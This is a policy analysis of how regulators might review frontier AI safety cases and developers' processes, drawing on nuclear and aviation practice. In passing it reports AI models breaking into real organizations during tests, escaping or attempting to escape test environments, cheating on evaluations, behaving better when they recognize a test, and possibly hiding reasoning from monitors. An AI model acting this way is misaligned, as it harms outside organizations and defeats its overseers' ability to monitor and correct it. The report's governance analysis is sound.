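Developers' public statements are weak evidence about which of them to trust, because a company can call for caution without sacrificing anything. Giving up something valuable is better evidence. The table lists the main examples from 2026.

| When | Developer | What it did | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | None; it avoided a possible future cost |
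| August | OpenAI | Stopped some training for two weeks and delayed a large run | Lost training time |
| August | Anthropic | Halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Lost testing and training time |
| September | Anthropic | Called for a slower pace and promised to admit outside evaluators | Little until the evaluators arrive |
| September | OpenAI | Agreed, and promised to admit evaluators too | Little until the evaluators arrive |
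| September | Meta | Suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited its own delay of a Muse model | None for the statement; lost time for the delay |
| September | OpenAI | Stopped training its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost training time and a planned product |

Anthropic's position changed most over the year. It loosened its own commitment in February, then its chief executive argued for pacing the whole industry in September. These positions are consistent if you think only a joint slowdown works, but they are also what you would expect from a company that doesn't want to be the only one held back by caution. Its August pause is better evidence of caution, since its new policy apparently left it more freedom to continue. Anthropic described that pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after disclosing that its models had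 broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests.

A regulator shouldn't sort companies by their political positions. For example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, yet Meta had held back one of its models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI, by contrast, has called for mandatory national rules, and Anthropic has drafted a bill. Both may sincerely want regulation, but large companies can also benefit from rules that are expensive for smaller competitors to follow.

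OpenAI gave up more than any other developer on this list, but that doesn't make it the most cautious. It paused in August after the Hugging Face break-in, while the public and Congress were watching, and a company that stops after an accident may just be limiting the damage. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of caution, because the reason was a problem in internal tests. But outsiders don't know what OpenAI lost from the delay, or whether it held GPT-6.2 Astra to the same standard.

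### Open-weight and new developers

A company that sells access to a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, and it loses revenue if it has to withdraw the model. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, can't monitor or withdraw the copies people have made, and may therefore never learn that its risk assessment was wrong. A process approval like the NRC's sorting rule depends on the operator reviewing experience and correcting mistakes, so an open-weight developer would need much stronger evidence before release.

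Open release helps review because outside researchers can study the model without asking the developer for access. Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower barriers to such models, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it can give a model away and still gain if outside programmers build on it. A small company may publish its weights because it has no better way to attract attention. Neither company can recall the weights if it discovers a mistake after release.

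New developers have less to lose than established ones and a shorter track record. A startup with a year's money left gains a great deal from one impressive release, and it may have closed before a penalty due in three years. An established developer has a bigger business to protect but may also have promised investors rapid growth. As with banks, a regulator would learn more about a developer's incentives from its current finances than from its age.

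### One approval for everyone, or several levels

If every developer could get process approval on the same terms, large companies would spend the smallest share of their revenue on it. Suppose staff, records and audits cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. The regulator would also be giving the same freedom to a developer with a comfortable lead and to one that needs a successful release before its money runs out. The second developer has more reason to understate the risks and would be harder to punish.

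A tiered approval system would give more freedom to developers that had earned it and review the others' models more closely, so the regulator would need a record of each company's conduct. The regulator could compare what the company predicted before each release with what happened afterwards, and check whether the company kept to its own published limits. It would also want to know whether the company or somebody else had told it about serious incidents. It would give very little weight to a company's signature on a letter or voluntary accord.

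One objection is that this would entrench incumbents. A new company has no record, so it would start with the slowest reviews in a market where a few weeks matter. Large companies would also have more influence over the standard, just as the nuclear industry wrote the procedures reviewers use to judge its new methods. A startup could reasonably suspect that the standard would suit the companies that wrote it. Aalo's hesitation about INPO reflects a similar worry that the existing system was made for a different kind of business.

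One reply is to apply the system only to models above a certain level of ability. This would exempt most new companies, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to document its tests. This is the best answer for now, but it will weaken as dangerous abilities get cheaper to develop and smaller companies eventually build models that have them. GPT-6.2 Sol shows that these abilities have already become cheaper.

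A regulator could also let newcomers build a record on less dangerous models and charge them less for their first reviews. This would reduce their disadvantage but not remove it, because someone would still have to examine an unknown company closely. Incumbents would not automatically start with the highest level of trust either. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both broke into real organizations in 2026, and a fair regulator would count those break-ins against the companies.

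AI developers disclosed some of these incidents themselves, and a regulator should hold the incidents against them less for that reason. If every reported incident lowers a company's standing, a company that looks for problems will rank below one that doesn't, and managers will quickly learn to stop looking. INPO addresses this by keeping its evaluations private while making sure that violations reach the NRC. An AI regulator could count a promptly reported near miss in a company's favor and reserve its heaviest penalties for incidents that the company knew about and hid.

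## How could process review be applied to AI safety cases?

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had begun using safety cases for its frontier models. A regulator could read each case before a launch, or it could approve OpenAI's process for producing them and rely on the resulting cases within limits. Both would be hard now, because researchers disagree about what an AI safety case should contain and few people have experience judging one.

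### How an AI safety case is built

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early statement of the idea, proposes that a developer write a safety case before a major decision such as a launch. Someone else would review the case before it went to the decision-maker. Everyone would assume the model is unsafe until the argument convinced them otherwise.

Their cases have four parts. The objective sets an acceptable level of risk. In their illustration, the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in 10 million per year. The scope describes the model, its safeguards and who can use it. The argument explains why the model meets the objective, and the evidence includes test reports, expert opinions and forecasts of how much the model might improve after release.

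No test could directly show that a model meets that objective. By the rule used earlier for software, such a demonstration would take about 30 million years of use without a disaster. Buhl and colleagues therefore sketch an "inability argument", in which experts list the abilities a model would need to cause a catastrophe and the developer shows that its model lacks them. This list matters as much as the list of hazards in a PRA, because an ability left off it won't be tested for.

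The inability argument no longer works for some models. After OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, it had to argue that its safeguards were good enough. Buhl and colleagues expected that developers would eventually need such arguments, but conceded that nobody yet knew how to reliably show that much more dangerous systems were safe.

A developer's safety framework covers all its frontier models, while a safety case covers one. In this report's terms, the framework is part of the process and the case is a product. But Buhl and colleagues say a safety case can't rely only on the developer having followed its framework. It must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, for example why a model that scores just below a threshold is safe enough to release.

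### What safety engineers criticize

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare this work with safety cases in older industries and find that AI researchers have adopted the term more than the method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases are mostly made after the model is finished, and argue that it is safe because the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and crash-free tests are only part of the evidence.

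They also criticize one published example that relies on test results alone to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why those results are enough. They object to other researchers' proposal to write a separate case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because decisions made there affect everything that follows. If developers write a case only to confirm a decision they have already made, the result is "paper safety", as with the Nimrod.

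Timing is a strong reason for process review, because a reviewer who receives only the finished case can't tell whether the developer ran three versions of a test and reported only the best one.

Feakins and colleagues also object to a suggestion that good arguments should become fixed standards, because a safety case should change with the system it describes. Their objection is fair for templates, but a standard can let analysts choose their method, as the PRA standard does.

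Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that safety cases encourage bad thinking, so developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This is probably true of the method at its best, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry.

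### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for using safety cases during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* covers reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Under the guidelines, a team should have structured safety documents before it continues any such run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

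OpenAI's guidelines cover how the team trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the checks that follow. In a dissent report, a colleague looks for holes in the safety case and separately estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a senior research leader can each veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the safety case. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

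This answers part of the complaint about timing. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal use or public release. OpenAI partly filled this gap in November by announcing that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release.

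The dissent report serves much the same purpose as Britain's independent nuclear safety assessment, and has the same weakness, because its writer works for the company that wants to proceed. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that managers at one level don't hold them all. He thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

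### Why a result needs its process

A safety case can report a test result accurately and still mislead. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

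The estimate was about 24 times higher when cheated runs were counted as successes than when they were counted as failures. METR did not consider the figures robust, and had warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A developer that put only the low figure in its safety case would have reported a real result, but a reviewer couldn't judge it without knowing the scoring rule, who chose it, and whether they chose it before seeing the scores.

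Tests can also cause harm. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests dated back to April, and a malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. A safety case for releasing Mythos 5 might describe its hacking ability correctly without mentioning that the test network was open to the outside world.

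OpenAI had a similar problem with the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report that two employees had emailed executives months earlier to say the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees are anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages.

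The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the July incident as a series of staff decisions about how to test a model of unknown ability, how closely to supervise it, and how soon to resume after a partial repair. A process reviewer could examine all of these decisions, whereas a reader of the system card would see at most the resulting test scores.

### What a developer would submit

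None of the AI laws and agreements described so far includes a process approval. A regulator could build one from existing AI proposals and the features that nuclear approvals share, such as a fixed method, numerical limits and sample inspections.

The developer would first submit its framework, its tests and scoring rules, the qualifications of the people who run them, and records of internal disagreements. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that developers could share the expected dates of a training run, the computing power and data it will use, how capable they expect the model to be, and how they will monitor it during training. The developer could also submit worked examples. The operator of the Vogtle nuclear plant had tried its sorting process on three systems before the NRC approved the process, and an AI developer could similarly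 submit complete safety cases for two or three earlier models, along with what happened after their release.

NRC practice also suggests a short completeness check before the full review starts. Staff would return an application that gave test scores without the scoring rules, left out failed attempts, or described tests of an earlier version of the model. They should also ask for a list of the tests that evaluators had no time to finish, because a reader could otherwise mistake an unfinished test for one that found no problems. AISI and Apollo both ran short of time with GPT-6 Astra.

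### A standard for the evaluators

AI evaluators have no published standard like the one for PRA reviewers. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's view that standards could provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

The largest developers are trying to write standards. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. They have modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing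 models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but nobody has said what powers it would have. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

An industry standard can be useful even if the government didn't write it. The nuclear industry, for example, drafted the NRC's requirements for new PRA methods. This suggests that an AI regulator should read the developers' standard line by line and endorse it with exceptions. The regulator would need to insist on rules for how to score cheating, minimum access and testing time, and what evaluators should do when a model seems to recognize a test.

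Another question is who should do the evaluating. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a developer's proposal to create a market of private assessors. It notes that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent. That seems right for the near future, because an AI developer's only real peers are a handful of direct competitors, whereas nuclear operators can borrow reviewers from dozens of other plants. If governments use private assessors, they could assign them at random and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment.

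### Templates and pilots

A template would save reviewers from having to work out the structure of every case. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have drafted templates for some arguments, including one that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. The NRC's experience with travelers suggests limiting a template to models that closely resemble one another, such as a fully reviewed model and a cheaper version of it. The template could set the headings and the minimum evidence and leave the argument to the developer, which would answer most of the objection from Feakins and colleagues.

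The regulator would then review two volunteers before accepting other applications, and it would learn more if the two developers used different methods. The idea of starting with two volunteers is inferred from the NRC's fire protection pilots, as is the main warning, which is about delay. Those two reviews took more than two years each, and a frontier model may lead the market for only a few months. The pilots should therefore cover a developer's process across several releases and have a deadline for producing guidance. For each release in the pilot, one team would apply the proposed process approval while another carried out a full review, using criteria the regulator had set in advance. The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot lacked such criteria at the start.

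OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four outside assessors are the closest thing to a pilot so far, although no regulator is involved. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers and whether monitors would detect such plans. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, but Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

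An approved process needs written rules on what staff may tell evaluators, and the evaluators need to have seen them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni protest their dismissal from the company's safety staff, where Wang had co-led the safety cases program. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, OpenAI accuses the three of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. They say they kept to the working norms of the time. Whoever is right, employees who can't tell what they may share will probably share very little.

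### Approved limits and the way back

The sample case by Buhl and colleagues already includes something like approved limits. It allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for a limited amount of further training. Once a model has used up these margins, the developer has to write a new case. A process approval could set similar limits for a whole series of models.

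InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, reported on 1 December 2026 that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed a related rule. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. One measure of ability would be perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that these scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code, so a regulator would need a measure it could check itself.

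It would also need to decide who judges whether a model has reached a threshold. After the Hugging Face break-in, some critics thought the models had plainly met OpenAI's Critical standard, because they had worked on their own over a weekend and combined several unknown software flaws. OpenAI didn't answer directly when a reporter asked whether they had, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). The safest rule is to require a full review if either the developer or an independent evaluator can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold.

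These changes would send a developer back for a full review:

| Change | Why the approval no longer covers it | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches a new capability threshold, or nobody can rule it out | The developer needs a different argument and perhaps new safeguards | Altman and Brockman's proposal |
| Further training or better supporting software uses up the agreed margin | The model may have abilities that the tests missed | Buhl and colleagues |
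| The developer adopts a new training method | Old tests may not reveal the new model's behavior | Inferred from NRC license amendments |
| The developer removes or replaces a safeguard | The safety argument may depend on it | Inferred from NRC license amendments |
| Monitors catch less than an agreed share of planted misbehavior | The model's written reasoning has become weaker evidence | Partly OpenAI; the fixed share is an inference |
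| More people or systems get access, or the developer publishes the weights | Mistakes could do more harm and be harder to reverse | OpenAI's reviews at each stage |
| The team that assesses risk loses key staff or changes its structure | The regulator approved the work of different people | Inferred from ONR's inspections |
| An incident contradicts the safety case | One of its assumptions is wrong | OpenAI's training guidelines |

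A company's reorganization can affect every later assessment. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and said that experienced leaders in each area reported to its head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The new arrangement may work just as well, but a regulator that had relied on the old one would still want to check whether it does.

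Within the limits, the developer could release models without waiting, and the regulator would choose some at random for a full review, without telling the developer in advance which ones. This step is an inference from nuclear inspections and the repeat readings in Gujarat. It matters more for AI because developers run most of the tests themselves.

Finally, the regulator must be able to suspend the approval. Suspension would stop new releases under the approved process, and if the fault lay in a shared method, the developer would also have to re-examine every model it had released using that method. Quick action is possible for models on a developer's own computers. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI's Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days after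 the escape in September. A regulator would need its own power to order such a halt, because a company may hesitate to pause if that would delay a launch.

### When process review becomes cheaper

Process review costs a lot at the start but saves money on each later release. Suppose, with invented figures, that a full review costs $2 million, and that approving and overseeing a developer's process costs $12 million over the life of the approval. Suppose also that the regulator still fully reviews a quarter of the releases.

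For n releases, reviewing every one costs 2n million dollars, and process review costs 12 + 0.25 × 2n. The two are equal at eight releases, when each costs $16 million, and process review is cheaper from the ninth onward. In general, the break-even number is

n = P / (F × (1 − s))

where P is the cost of the approval, F is the cost of a full review and s is the share of releases that get one.

The share of models fully reviewed is likely to be higher than a quarter in practice. Between 3 September and 17 November 2026, OpenAI released five models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. At least two reached a threshold that none of its earlier public models had reached, GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity and GPT-6.2 Astra in AI self-improvement. Both would have needed a full review under the scheme. If the regulator had also sampled a quarter of the other three, it would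 have fully reviewed 2.75 of the five models on average, or 55%.

At that share, process review becomes cheaper only from the fourteenth release, which OpenAI would reach in about seven months at its autumn pace. If the company changed its training method after ten releases and needed a new approval, the regulator would have spent $23 million, compared with $20 million under product review. So the scheme saves money only if a developer releases many similar models and keeps its methods stable for a while. Releasing many similar models looks realistic, but keeping methods stable that long does not, at least this year.

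Developers might prefer process approval even when it costs the regulator more, because it would let them launch most models without waiting. A regulator could reasonably charge them for that.

### One flaw in many models

Process review also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose a developer releases 20 models, and each full review has a 5% chance of missing a serious fault. If the mistakes are independent, the regulator should expect one bad release among the 20. The chance of at least one is about 64%, but the chance of five or more is only about 0.3%.

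Now suppose the regulator approves one process, with a 5% chance that a flaw in it spoils the assessment of every model. The expected number of bad releases is still one, but there is a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance that all 20 are bad. If the same attack works on all of them, 20 faulty models at once may do much more harm than the same number spread over several years.

The sampled reviews are supposed to catch this. If each release has a one-in-four chance of a full review, and a full review has a one-in-two chance of noticing the flaw, the regulator has a one-in-eight chance of finding it at each release. On average the regulator would find the flaw at the eighth release, but there would still be about a 7% chance that it had found nothing after all 20. If the full reviewers used the same tests as the developer, they might never find the flaw, so they should use different tests wherever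 they can, even if these are less convenient.

A single training mistake at OpenAI affected several models, much as the omission in Westinghouse's fuel models affected many products. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during training, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning from monitors. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on the community site Skool, lists GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini versions among the affected models. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor.

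Reviewing every model in full doesn't guarantee that mistakes will be independent either. The same few evaluators might run the same tests on all 20 models, so the difference between the two approaches is smaller than the example suggests.

### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

A nuclear regulator that approves a process can rely on a mature standard for PRAs and on decades of records of pump, valve and diesel generator failures. AI regulators have no comparable standard, and no records in which to look up how often, for example, a safeguard against bioweapons fails.

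Data are scarce partly because severe failures are rare. Minor failures of AI models are common, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. It also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 100 independent runs would have about a 78% chance of including at least one attempt. Regulators could therefore measure how well a developer predicts and handles small failures much sooner than nuclear regulators could learn from core damage. But these records become less useful with each new generation of models, since the next model may fail in different ways.

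Unlike a pump, an AI model may also recognize that it is being tested. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra often wrote that it was in a test, and a model that behaves better under observation could pass every test in an approved process. This is a serious objection because the fault would affect all the tests, including the regulator's. OpenAI's guidelines suggest tracking how often models recognize tests and blocking a run if the rate exceeds a set level. That helps as long as the model writes down what it has noticed. Monitoring real use is a better safeguard, though it finds the problem only after release.

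Monitoring has also become less reliable, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed. If a regulator approved a process because monitors could read the model's reasoning, the evidence for that approval would get weaker with each new model, even if the developer followed the process perfectly. The approval could include a minimum detection rate and lapse when a model fell below it, but a lapse would require a full review at a time when full reviews have become harder.

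AI methods also change faster than a regulator can approve them. Regulators could partly address this by approving the rules for changing methods as well as the methods themselves, as the FDA does with change control plans, and by letting approvals expire after perhaps a year. But an approval that expires sooner covers fewer releases, so it is less likely to recover its cost.

The comparison works better for how companies organize their work than for their risk estimates. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. A regulator can check, without modeling how often AI catastrophes happen, whether anyone answers alerts at night, whether staff can stop a test, and whether managers act on warnings.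 It could approve and inspect these parts of a process now, and wait to rely on the risk estimates until someone shows that they are meaningful.

### The case for reviewing every major release

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring full approval for every model that uses more than a set amount of computing power, following the FAA's procedure for certifying new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission to start training. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. The regulator would then check the results and, if satisfied, issue a document stating how the developer may release the model and what protections the developer must maintain.

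The strongest argument for reviewing each frontier model individually is that there are so few of them. Training one costs so much that only a handful of companies can do it, and the regulator would deal with each company individually. Nuclear regulators turned to process approval because a plant has thousands of valves, far more than the number of frontier models. Process review saves the least work when there are few releases, which is also when each mistake can matter most.

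*Certified Safe* also cites the two deaths in American commercial flying between 2010 and 2024, a period with more than ten million flights a year. That figure overstates what certification achieved because it leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. A supporter of full review could blame those crashes on the FAA's delegation to Boeing, but full review also fails if the company doesn't tell the reviewer what it knows, as the decision about the pilots' manual showed.

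The proposal acknowledges that developers might use a model internally without permission, that computing power may be a poor guide to danger, and that reviews could slow American companies down. It also acknowledges two problems that apply just as much to process review. Someone has to write a complete list of what a safe model must demonstrate and design experiments that reliably demonstrate it. A regulator that can't do this for one model would be unable to judge a developer's general method for doing it.

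At present, the better argument is for a full review of every model that reaches a new threshold or might have reached one, with process approval for its close relatives once the regulator has some experience. A cheaper version of an approved model, with the same safeguards and lower scores, doesn't need as much attention as the original. Developers would object to waiting for reviews of the larger models, and the delay would hurt a company with a lead of a few months. But the reviews would give the regulator a record of what several companies predicted about their models and what outsiders then found, which no developer could supply alone.
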